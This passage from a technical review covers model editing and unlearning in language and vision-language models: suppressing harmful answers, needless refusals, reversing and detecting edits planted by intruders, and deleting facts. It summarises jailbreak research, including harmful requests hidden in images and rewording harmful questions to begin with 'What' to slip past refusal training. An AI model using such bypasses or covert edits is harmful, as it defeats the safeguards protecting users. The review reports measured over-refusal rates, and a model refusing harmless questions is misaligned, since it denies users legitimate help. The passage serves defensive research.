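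Han and colleagues observe that editing remains largely a research technique and that people who deploy models tend to trust retrieval and external memories more. They blame this mostly on inadequate tests of locality. The way models generate answers deserves as much attention, because users read whole replies and these benchmarks mostly ask for a few words. For Torvander's edit, a more realistic test would leave the new fact out of the prompt, ask for a paragraph about the woman in the photograph, and check whether the model mentions a cello later in the paragraph.

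## Suppressing an unwanted behaviour

A correction such as Torvander's gives one new answer to one question about one subject, but a behaviour can't be specified this way. If an operator wants the model to stop giving instructions for making weapons, those instructions could concern thousands of devices, and a user may ask for them directly, as a scene in a novel, or in a photograph of a handwritten note. *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a word or short phrase usually identifies what a model should forget to protect privacy, whereas harmful knowledge takes a sentence or a passage to express.

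Nobody can list the full edit scope of a request to suppress an unwanted behaviour, and its boundary is a matter of judgement. For example, a chemistry student who asks why a compound is unstable should get an answer. A developer therefore has to count both the harmful answers that remain and the needless refusals of harmless questions.

Object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the image, is even harder to specify. If a model adds a fork to a photograph of an empty plate, "There is a fork" is wrong for that photograph but may be right for the next, so training the model against the sentence would also make it less likely to mention real forks. A remedy has to make the answer depend more on the image, but Han and colleagues found that ordinary edits can make it depend less. The experiments below all concern harmful content, so their success rates do not carry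 over to object hallucination.

### Editing text-only models

ROME and MEMIT take their key from the name of a subject, but a harmful request spread over several sentences has no such name, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. Their editor, DINM, starts from one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the model's internal states for the two responses differ most, then trains one MLP matrix in that layer to make the safe response more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also adds a sentence to every later request, with an instruction to answer if the request is reasonable.

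Wang and colleagues tested text-only models on SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts (wordings designed to get round refusals). After an edit on a single example, the share of safe responses to other harmful inputs rose from 44% to 87% in Llama 2 and from 47% to 97% in Mistral 7B. Part of the gain comes from the added sentence. When the edited inputs are counted as well, the sentence alone raised safe responses from 44% to 65% in Llama 2 and from 46% to 72% in Mistral, while the weight change alone raised them to 82% and 80%.

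The edited Mistral sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court. DINM lowered Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 51% to 43%. Refusal training, which fine-tunes a model on many harmful requests paired with safe responses, lowered it to 10%. In Llama 2, which already had chat training, accuracy stayed above 51% with both methods.

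Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the "toxic region" of the network, while refusal training only bypasses it. They trained a probe to measure the toxicity of the weights, and the toxicity it measured in the edited region fell by just 2.7% after DINM, which is weak evidence of erasure.

Some of the safe responses are also in doubt, because Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that edited models often produced strings such as "Car. Car. Car.", which safety classifiers accept. They applied DINM to six text-only models, using settings strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe responses. Llama 3, Ministral and Mistral then produced almost nothing but repetition, and only Qwen2-7B did not noticeably repeat itself. Gentler settings reduced the repetition but left more unsafe responses. Some of the 97% for Mistral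 may therefore be repetition, which Wang and colleagues also observed in their edited models.

Dong and colleagues also made ten edits in sequence, each against a different harmful request. Failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive responses, fell steadily only in Llama 2. In Ministral, the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in eight other languages, again with Qwen2-7B as the main exception.

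### Does training on text protect against images?

Because the same language model answers typed and pictured requests, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether unlearning on text alone would be enough for both. They trained LoRA adapters in the language part of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 to make harmful answers less likely, make a stock refusal more likely, and keep ordinary answers close to the original model's. Their unlearning thus includes some refusal training.

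Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored the answers. On Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that hide the harmful part of a request in an image, LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5%. On JailbreakV, a more varied set, it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions stayed at about 68%. The text-only training took 2.2 hours, while unlearning on pictures and text took 14.7.

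Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with pictures adds nothing, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Their unlearning with pictures used only FigStep, a small set of images of written harmful requests, and left the two rates at 28.5% and 21.0%. Refusal training on the more varied JailbreakV pictures reached 7.9% on Jailbreak in Pieces, almost matching text-only unlearning. The variety of the examples may therefore explain the difference, as Chakraborty and colleagues partly acknowledge.

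Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, applied the same three-part training to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. When the models were trained on text, Llama Guard flagged fewer than 0.5% of their answers to FigStep images. Training on pictures protected less well against typed questions about the same topics. Llama Guard flagged 13.9% of the answers from LLaVA, 9.7% from IDEFICS and 2.8% from InstructBLIP.

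The protection from text training was also fragile. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, including role play and other languages. Llama Guard flagged 16% of LLaVA's answers as unsafe, 19% of InstructBLIP's and 39% of IDEFICS's. They also report that 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviours returned, but they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a return, including nonsense.

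The proposed remedy, CrossInf, estimates which parts of the language model connect the training examples to a few examples in the other medium, and trains only those parts. It reduced the share of flagged answers for the new images to zero in all three models. Some of those answers may still be harmful, however, because in a sample labelled by three people, Llama Guard missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that the people judged harmful.

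### Needless refusals

*SafeEraser* measures both kinds of error in VLMs. The benchmark has 3,000 images and 28,800 question–answer pairs, and its forget set covers six categories of harm. Chen, Deng and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Every method reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 3%, from about 64% in the smaller model and 62% in the larger.

They then put the harmful questions to the models again with harmless pictures. If the original picture showed a bomb and the question was how to assemble the object, the new picture might show a bookshelf. The models refused 98.6% to 100% of the time. They had evidently learned to react to the wording of the question, whatever the picture showed. (The count seems to include meaningless answers, because one method scored 100% here although its models never refused a harmful question.)

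The proposed remedy, Prompt Decouple loss, adds such harmless pairs to the training, with the original model's answers as targets. Refusals fell to 27–32%, while harmful answers stayed below 6%. The refusal rate is still high, especially since the training and the test used the same kind of pair.

Refusal training can tie refusals to even smaller details. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, examined VLGuard, a widely used set of safety examples for VLMs. More than 80% of its harmless questions begin with "What", while "Share" begins only harmful ones. The researchers reworded harmful questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They compared refusal training with two unlearning methods: NPO, which makes the model depart from its original responses to harmful inputs, and RMU, which scrambles its internal states for them. These are the results for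 LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, in percent:

| Model | Harmful answers | After "What" | Needless refusals | After "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe training pairs removed | 65.7 | 90.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

In the "What" column, a success means that at least one of three rewordings produces a harmful answer. With a single rewording, the success rate is 24.7% after refusal training and 5.1% after RMU. On another dataset, SPA-VL, without any rewording, refusal training raised the rate of needless refusals from 14.7% to 68.7%, while RMU raised it only to 18.1%.

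Unlearning's advantage is probably smaller than it appears from the refusal columns. After RMU, 94% of the responses to harmful questions were irrelevant, and only 5% were refusals. If the model also gives irrelevant answers to harmless questions, those answers are not counted as needless refusals. Accuracy on VQAv2, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, fell only from 78.5% to 77.0%, so the damage is not general, but these questions are rarely similar to the harmful ones.

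The second row of the table shows why this task should not be treated as data removal. Chen, Yao and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA without the picture–text pairs that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, and it was as harmful as the original, presumably because the language model had already learned the relevant material from text. An unlearning method that matched this version would leave the harmful behaviour in place, so successful "safety unlearning" is a form of suppression.

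### When only the combination is harmful

An operator may not want a model to produce a picture of a child drinking wine. Deleting the concept of a child or of wine would also damage harmless pictures, such as family scenes or restaurant tables. *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the triple of object, relation and object, in this case child, drinking and wine.

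Their method first draws a small graph with the objects as nodes and the relations as edges. One edge, "drinking" between "child" and "wine", is the target. The graph also contains neighbours to preserve: the same relation with other objects, such as an adult drinking wine, and another relation between the same objects, such as a child standing next to a bottle. An image generator and a language model supply pictures and captions for each part. The method then trains a LoRA adapter to minimise

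L = L₃ + αL₂ + βL₁ + δL₄ + γL_c + λL_adv,

where the Greek letters are weights. Most terms raise or lower the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and its caption's.

| Term | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L₃ | Lowers similarity for the target | A child drinking wine |
| L₁ | Keeps similarity high for safe relations | An adult drinking wine |
| L₂ | Keeps similarity high for single objects | A child; a bottle of wine |
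| L₄ | Keeps similarity high for unrelated material | The Eiffel Tower |
| L_c | Keeps the model close to the original | – |
| L_adv | Lowers similarity for disguised versions of the target | "A youngster sipping Merlot" |

Anilkumar and colleagues tested this on CLIP, which matches pictures with text, using a child eating a hamburger as a harmless stand-in. Similarity fell from 0.30 to −0.39 for reworded captions, from 0.25 to −0.24 for captions that moved the scene to an unusual setting, and from 0.27 to −0.43 for pictures in unusual styles, such as Van Gogh's. Average similarity for four kinds of material to be preserved changed by only 0.01 to 0.06. Training with L₃ alone also suppressed the target but did much more damage elsewhere.

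The preserved examples include a happy child, a hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower, which are fairly easy to separate from the target. A child holding a hamburger without eating it would be a harder test, but Anilkumar and colleagues leave a benchmark of such near misses to future work. They also leave generative models to future work, so the results do not show that a model would stop describing or drawing the combination.

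The strongly negative similarities also suggest suppression. A reference model retrained without any pictures of children eating hamburgers would probably still give such a picture and its caption a positive similarity score, because it would have learned about children, eating and hamburgers separately.

Suppressing the match could even make a system less safe. Anilkumar and colleagues list content moderation among the possible uses, but a moderation system that relies on CLIP to find pictures of children drinking wine needs to recognise this combination, as does a VLM meant to warn parents about what is happening in a photograph. The method is better suited to models that generate images than to models that interpret them.

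### When to use a filter

An output filter works outside the VLM and leaves its weights unchanged, so it cannot damage the model's knowledge, and the operator can adjust or remove it at any time. However, a filter needs computation for every answer, whereas refusal training and unlearning need it only once. Llama Guard 4, which Balaji and colleagues used, has 12 billion parameters, more than any of the VLMs whose answers it judged.

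In Balaji and colleagues' study, Llama Guard caught 51% of the answers that people had labelled harmful and wrongly flagged 2.9% of those labelled safe. If such a filter had the same error rates and 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, it would block about 5 harmful answers and 29 safe ones. The sample came entirely from safety tests, so a filter might flag ordinary conversation less often.

Adding a filter to an unlearned model helps less than the filter's overall detection rate suggests. Llama Guard missed 49% of harmful answers overall but 74% of those from unlearned models, which often complied only partly or subtly. Operators should therefore test the filter on the modified model's own answers.

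A filter is the better tool when the operator controls access to the model and the rule depends on circumstances, such as the user's age or a policy that changes often. It also suits harmful combinations, because it can assess the finished answer together with the picture while leaving the VLM's understanding of both intact. For invented objects, a filter could check whether each object named in the answer appears in the picture; a fixed replacement answer cannot do this. However, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

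## Undoing an edit

An operator may want to undo an edit because it was wrong, it damaged other answers, or an intruder made it. Suppose an intruder has made the model say that Torvander plays the tuba. Overwriting this with "the violin" would be another edit, with its own side effects. Edit reversal instead tries to restore the answer the model gave before the edit, whether or not that answer was right. How well this works depends on whether the operator still has a record of the change, a separate module that contains it, or only the edited weights. Much of the evidence comes from text-only models.

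### With a record of the change

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add an update Δ to an existing matrix W. An operator who stored Δ can subtract it to recover W, apart from rounding errors. A ROME update takes little space to store because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Anyone who kept the original weights can reload them, as researchers do between tests in most VLM editing benchmarks.

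Subtracting an update restores the original weights exactly only if they haven't changed since the edit. In the earlier two-dimensional example, W = [[2,0],[0,1]] and the first edit gives the key (1,0) the value (0,3). A second ROME edit, calculated from the matrix that already contains the first, then gives the key (0.6,0.8) the value (1,2). If the operator subtracts only the first update, the key (0.6,0.8) produces (2.2,0.2) instead of (1,2), and the key (1,0) produces (2.6,−0.36) instead of its original (2,0). Subtracting the updates in reverse order and then redoing the edits worth keeping is safer. Subtracting the updates from a MEMIT batch undoes every edit in the batch.

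### With the edit in its own module

Memory-based editors, including VLM editors such as MSCKE and ReasonEdit, leave the original weights alone, so an operator can undo an edit by deleting its entry. This follows from their design, provided that no other stored edit applies to the same question. If the edit is a sentence in the prompt, the operator deletes the sentence.

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents SoLA, a text-only editor designed to allow this kind of reversal. SoLA trains a separate LoRA module for each edit and then freezes it. It also stores the model's internal state at the last token of the edited question as the edit's key. For each new question, the first edited layer compares the question's state with all the stored keys. If the nearest key is less than 0.01 away, the model uses that key's module to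 answer. Otherwise the original model answers alone. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate this on five questions. Asked which constellation contains Nu Cancri, the model first answered "Hydra", then "Cancer" after the edit, and "Hydra" again after they deleted the edit's key. Deleting the keys for three other edits also restored the model's original answers, which were wrong, as undoing an edit should. They kept the key for the fifth edit, and that edit still worked.

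Five examples illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it succeeds. They include no reworded questions and no question whose state is also close to another edit's key. If SoLA learned an edit from several wordings, it stored a key for each, and the operator has to delete them all to undo the edit. Deleting a key leaves the trained module in storage.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) pointed out that operators can undo edits held in external modules, such as those of SERAC and GRACE, by removing the modules. Luo and colleagues later described SoLA as the first reversible editor, but its more specific contribution is to give every edit its own module. MELO, an earlier editor, groups edits into clusters and may train the same module repeatedly, which makes it harder to remove a single edit.

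### With only the edited weights

Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has edited has neither the update nor the original weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reverse edits in this situation with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of v₁, v₂, …. The numbers σ₁, σ₂, …, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest. Each component takes the part of a key that lies along its v, multiplies it by its σ, and outputs the result along its u.

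A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong enough to override the old answer, so it may be among the largest components of the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues remove the top k components. This needs no training and no information about the edit.

Suppose that the top component lines up exactly with the update, whose row points along v. Dropping it leaves W(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This matrix acts like the original, except that it sends the part of any key along v to zero. This removes the edit, but it may also remove part of the old value. For example, let W turn the key (1,0) into (1,0,0) and the key (0,1) into (0,2,0), and let an edit change the first value to (0,0,9). The edited matrix has singular values 9 and 2. Dropping the larger component removes the edit, but the key (1,0) now produces (0,0,0) instead of its old value, (1,0,0). In a real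 layer, the C⁻¹ in ROME's formula turns v away from the edited key, so more of the old value can survive. Other layers may also still carry the fact.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits, made one at a time. They counted how often the model's next token matched the original model's (old answer back) and how often it matched the edit (edit still there). The results are in percent:

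| Model | Old answer back, k = 1 | Edit still there, k = 1 | Best k | Old answer back, best k | Edit still there, best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 7.4 | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 60.7 | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5 | 95.5 | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9 | 62.9 | 12 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

In GPT2-XL, the top component points in nearly the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, no single component averages more than 0.37, which explains why dropping one has so little effect there.

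Reversing an edit removes the new answer more often than it restores the original one. In Llama 3, about 14% of cases end with a third answer. The same happened in GPT2-XL, which originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and after the reversal it answered Mexico.

Matching only the next token is also a lenient test. GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after reversal it continued with "the north of the country". This counts as a match because both begin with "the". Several of the published examples are similar, so the rates overstate how often reversal restored a specific fact.

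The right number of components to drop depends on the editor. For ROME, dropping 15 works almost as well as the best choice in all four models. For MEND, dropping one component from each edited matrix of GPT-J brings back 71% of the old answers, but dropping two brings back only 11%. AlphaEdit's updates are much less prominent. Reversing them takes 475 components in GPT2-XL, where 81% of old answers return, and 2,162 in Llama 3, where 64% do. An operator who doesn't know which editor was used, and has no original answers for comparison, would have trouble choosing how many components to drop.

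The same calculation could be applied to the language part of a VLM, and MultEdit's updates are also rank-one matrices. But the largest components of a VLM's matrices may also help process image tokens, so restoring the answers to typed questions would not show that answers about pictures had recovered.

### Why overwriting is not deletion

Reversal helps an operator whose model someone has tampered with, but it threatens Torvander's privacy. Suppose a developer tries to protect her by replacing Ystad with Malmö. The SVD procedure receives neither name, so if the model outputs "Ystad" again afterward, the edit must have suppressed the original answer without deleting the information needed to produce it from the weights.

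A failed reversal would not prove that the edit deleted the old fact. Dropping components can damage the old answer along with the edit, and other methods can recover an old answer without changing any weights. AlphaEdit's edits are harder to reverse because they are spread over many components, but this is not evidence that AlphaEdit removes more of the old fact.

### Detecting an edit and reading it from the weights

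Before reversing an edit, an operator has to know that someone edited the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?*, an earlier paper from Youssef's group, trains a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, the classifier receives the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. ROME edits stand out because the model is unusually confident in them and its internal states for edited and unedited facts separate clearly. MEND edits are harder to detect because they raise the model's confidence in both edited and unedited facts, and the internal states for the two overlap.

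An operator who knows none of the edits can still train the classifier by making edits in another model built on the same base. According to the paper, the classifier keeps its performance when moved from one model to the other. However, the operator must already have a list of facts to check, and an intruder could have changed facts that are not on it.

Youssef and colleagues try to do without the list. They train their method, EditScope, on 600 edited versions of one matrix, each with a known new answer. EditScope puts each version into the model, feeds in the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trains other weights until the model outputs that version's new answer. Given an edited matrix it had not seen, the trained model output the new answer in 89% to nearly 100% of cases for ROME and a close variant, above 99% for MEND, and below 3% for AlphaEdit.

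In the tampering example, EditScope might find "the tuba" but not whose instrument it was supposed to be. A separate classifier predicts the kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. With 30 kinds, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3. EditScope's 600 training examples were edits to the original matrix, and an operator who has that matrix can restore it directly. EditScope is therefore mainly useful if its training carries over from a related model.

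A simpler check tests only whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues dropped between 0 and 15 components and had the model continue unrelated texts each time. GPT-J produced an average of 2.5 different continuations per text with edited weights, compared with 1.4 with unedited weights. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.8 with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited weights. All these detection and tracing results come from text-only models.

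### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping the top components reverses every edit at once. An operator who wants to remove the tuba would also lose any useful corrections stored in the same matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to separate them, again in text-only models. Their method assumes that the operator knows which facts to reverse, but it needs neither the original weights nor a list of the edits to keep. It works in four steps:

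1. Decompose the edited matrix and take its largest components, 512 of them in most of the models.
2. Build a reference model that lacks these components altogether. Its answers serve as an estimate of what the original model would have answered.
3. Give every entry of each u and v in these components its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. After gating, rescale each vector to its original length.
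4. Train the gates so that the model's next-token probabilities for the selected facts approach those of the reference model. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last token of the subject's name.

One component may contain parts of several edits in different entries, so shrinking some entries could remove the tuba edit and leave the other corrections in place.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits from the CounterFact dataset and selected 50 to reverse. They compared their method with simple re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to overwrite the selected edits with the reference model's answers. The table gives two of the combinations they tested. "Reversed" is the percentage of selected facts on which the model's next token matches the original model's, and "kept" is the percentage of the other 50 on which it still matches the edited model's.

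| Method | ROME on Mistral-7B: reversed | ROME on Mistral-7B: kept | AlphaEdit on Llama 3: reversed | AlphaEdit on Llama 3: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 31 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| Drop all top components | 84 | 31 | 51 | 35 |
| Simple re-editing | 81 | 94 | 51 | 79 |
| Gated reversal | 84 | 90 | 50 | 57 |

The first row is the baseline before any reversal. The test questions reword the edit prompts, and some edits had not carried over to the new wording, so nearly a third of the selected answers in Mistral already matched the original model's. Gated reversal raises the share of matching answers by 53 points in Mistral and 24 in Llama 3.

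In both cases, simple re-editing reverses about as many facts as gated reversal and keeps more of the other edits. Gated reversal does better on another dataset, zsRE. With ROME on Mistral, it keeps 93% of the other edits, compared with 77% for re-editing, and both methods reverse at least 95% of the selected edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that re-editing does more damage when many of the facts share a subject. An operator could try both methods and check the results, but only on edits already known to be worth keeping.

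Both methods take their targets from the reference model, which limits what they can achieve. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the reference model agrees with the original on only 51% of the selected facts, so better gates alone probably wouldn't help much. The wording of the test also matters. When Jiang and colleagues used the exact prompts from the ROME edits on Mistral, agreement with the original model rose from 5% to only 49%.

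Reversing some edits while keeping the others becomes harder as the number of edits grows. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, using the gates to reverse 50 of them preserved only 44% of the others, while re-editing preserved 56%.

### Edits that later training removes

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for a new task, which can also erase the edit unintentionally. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, using 254 configurations of text-only models, editors and training methods. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits that succeeded before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning. The low-rank column covers LoRA and its variant DoRA.

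| Model and editor | Before | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5–85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 81.7–84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5–45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5–55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.0–46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5–51.5 | 24.4 |

Edits usually decay, but how much depends heavily on the model. GPT-J lost almost none of its edits under full fine-tuning, while Llama 2 lost most of its edits. On CounterFact, at least 94% of MEMIT's edits to GPT-J still counted as successful after fine-tuning. CounterFact is an easier test, however, because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

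A model can lose an edit without returning to its old answer. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 edited with AlphaEdit scored about 48% on CounterFact, whether it had received 100 edits or 10,000. A model that had returned to its old answers should score much lower, since it would usually rank them above the new ones. Guessing would score about 50%, so the training may have disrupted both answers.

AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions in which AlphaEdit stores its changes, because existing knowledge hardly uses them. This explanation is doubtful for full fine-tuning. In plain gradient descent, each token's update to a weight matrix is a column vector times that token's key, written as a row, so directions absent from the training data's keys should barely change. The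 explanation is more plausible for LoRA, which starts from random directions.

Fine-tuning can also be a deliberate way to remove edits. Training only the edited layers removed the edits effectively, with a modest loss of performance on the new task. Surprisingly, training only the other layers removed more edits than training all layers, possibly because earlier layers produce the keys. If those layers change, the key for Torvander's name may no longer match the one the edit used, even though the edited matrix is intact.

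Sequential tests by Huang and colleagues give related evidence for VLMs. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on new edits gradually undid earlier ones, but because the later changes were also edits, the result does not show what ordinary training on a new task would do. VLM developers may also train only the projector. An edit in the language model would then work exactly as before for typed questions, which never pass through the projector, but it could fail for photographs because the language model would receive different image tokens. After such training, the developer would need to retest the correction to Torvander's instrument with her picture, even if it still works with her name.

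## Deleting a fact with an editing method

An editor works the same way whatever the new answer is, so a developer can stop a model from naming Torvander's home town by changing only the editor's target. ROME, for example, would search for a value that makes the model answer "I don't know" instead of "Ystad". Researchers dispute whether this counts as unlearning (see the section on what counts as success). The results depend on the target, the editor and the number of facts to remove, and most of the evidence comes from text-only models.

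### What to put in place of the fact

Researchers have tried four kinds of target:

| Target | Reply to "Where did Elna Torvander grow up?" | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know." | The model refuses other questions too |
| False answer | "In Malmö." | The model invents more answers elsewhere |
| Avoidant answer | "I have no information about her, but Astrid Lindgren grew up near Vimmerby." | The target is long, which makes the edit harder |
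| Lower probability of the true answer | Whatever becomes most likely instead | Nobody controls what the model says |

The developer does the last of these by reversing ROME's search to look for a value that makes "Ystad" unlikely. Hase and colleagues used this method in one of their tests.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared refusals, false answers and lower probability, though they used fine-tuning instead of editors. They made two text-only models forget real public figures. For each method, they divided the accuracy lost on other facts by the accuracy lost on the targeted facts, so a ratio above 1 means that the model lost more accuracy on facts it should have kept. In Llama 3, the ratio was about 0.3 for methods that lower the probability of the original text, 0.44 to 0.54 for refusals, and 0.61 to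 1.30 for false answers.

False answers do harm partly because they contradict one another. One training passage may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages pushed the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages. Ye and colleagues then wrote a single consistent false biography for each person. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell from 49% to 38%, with almost no further loss on other facts. But the improvement disappeared if even a tenth of the passages were inconsistent.

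Even if the false answers are consistent, training a model to state them makes it more likely to invent things in general. On a test of hallucination, Llama 3's share of sound responses fell from 71% to between 38% and 45% after training on false answers, but fell only to about 66% after training that only lowered probabilities. A false home town is also a poor solution for Torvander because it adds a new falsehood about her to the model.

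Training a VLM to refuse questions about certain facts can also make it worse at describing images. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision 1,000 invented profiles, each with a face and an eye scan, then fine-tuned it to refuse questions about a tenth of them. Another model graded the answers out of 10. The score fell from 7.9 to 5.0 on picture questions about the private facts to be forgotten, and by about as much, from 7.6 to 4.5, on questions about what was visible in the pictures. This was the worst result among six combinations of model and forget-set size. In Qwen2.5-VL, the same training lowered the score for visible content only from 7.7 to 6.6.

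### Editors against unlearning methods

Li and colleagues argued that unlearning is editing towards an empty answer. They ran five editing methods with refusals as the target answers and compared them with four unlearning methods, all in text-only models. They used two sets of facts. The first has 217 questions about the real world, whose answers the models had learned in their original training, and the models had to forget 40 of them. The second, from the PISTOL benchmark, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They fine-tuned the models on all 400, then tried to make them forget 20.

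The score is the share of the words in the right answer that appear in the model's answer. It should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.00 on the contracts. These are some of the results for Llama 2 afterwards:

| Method | Real-world facts: forget | Real-world facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
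|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference (GD) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to get the forget set wrong. GD does this too, but also trains the model to get the retain set right. This gives GD an advantage over the editing methods, which do not use the retain set.

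On the real-world facts, AlphaEdit forgot much more than GD and also kept slightly more. WISE forgot about as much as GD and kept more than either. AlphaEdit did badly on the contracts. With 40 contract facts to forget, its retain score dropped to 0.01, compared with 0.02 for gradient ascent and 0.80 for GD. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation is that AlphaEdit protects keys sampled from general text that includes no contracts. Questions about similar contracts probably have overlapping keys, so an edit to one disturbs the others. This explanation fits the results for Llama 2, which still scored 0.73 on real-world facts after the 40 edits, but not those for Mistral, which lost the real-world facts as well.

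The advantage on real-world facts is also less general than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues tried five sizes of forget set, and GD did worst at 40, the size used in the table. At 80, GD scored 0.17 on the forget set and 0.76 on the retain set, close to AlphaEdit's 0.11 and 0.75. At 100, GD removed everything in the forget set and scored 0.78 on the retain set. In Mistral, with 40 facts, GD had a forget score of 0.00 and a retain score of 0.52, against AlphaEdit's 0.26 and 0.66, which puts GD ahead if both scores count equally. In Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit's forget score was still 0.52, though GD removed almost nothing. Editors are worth including in such comparisons, but these results do not show that they are better in general.

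Rewording the questions brought back some answers. AlphaEdit's forget score in Llama 2 rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46.

### Tailored refusals and merged questions

AlphaEdit sometimes suppressed the answer but left the model producing strange strings of words instead of a sensible refusal. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusal to each question before the edit, with three examples to follow. Each refusal had to mention the subject of the question, as in "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." They then used these refusals as the targets for the edit.

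Twenty people judged that the refusals from both AlphaEdit and WISE now fitted the questions better. AlphaEdit also withstood rewording better, with its forget score on reworded questions falling from 0.21 to 0.10 in a test with 20 facts. But the more natural refusals made WISE worse at its main task of suppressing the right answers, and its forget score on the original questions rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

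Li and colleagues' other technique joins several questions into one text and edits them together. This is possible for deletion because many deletions can share one refusal, whereas corrections need different answers. With 80 separate edits, ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama 2's answers to everything. With five questions in each edit, and so only 16 edits, ROME scored 0.05 on the forget set and 0.67 on the retain set, and MEMIT scored 0.05 and 0.70, which is about as good as AlphaEdit. The results depend heavily on the number of questions per edit. With two, both editors still ruined the model, and with ten, they left forget scores of about 0.6.

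### Comparing the edited model with a retrained one

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested editing on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. They started with a version of Llama 2 that had learned about all the authors and made one edit for every question in a forget set covering a tenth of the data. They compared the edited models with a reference model trained only on the other nine tenths.

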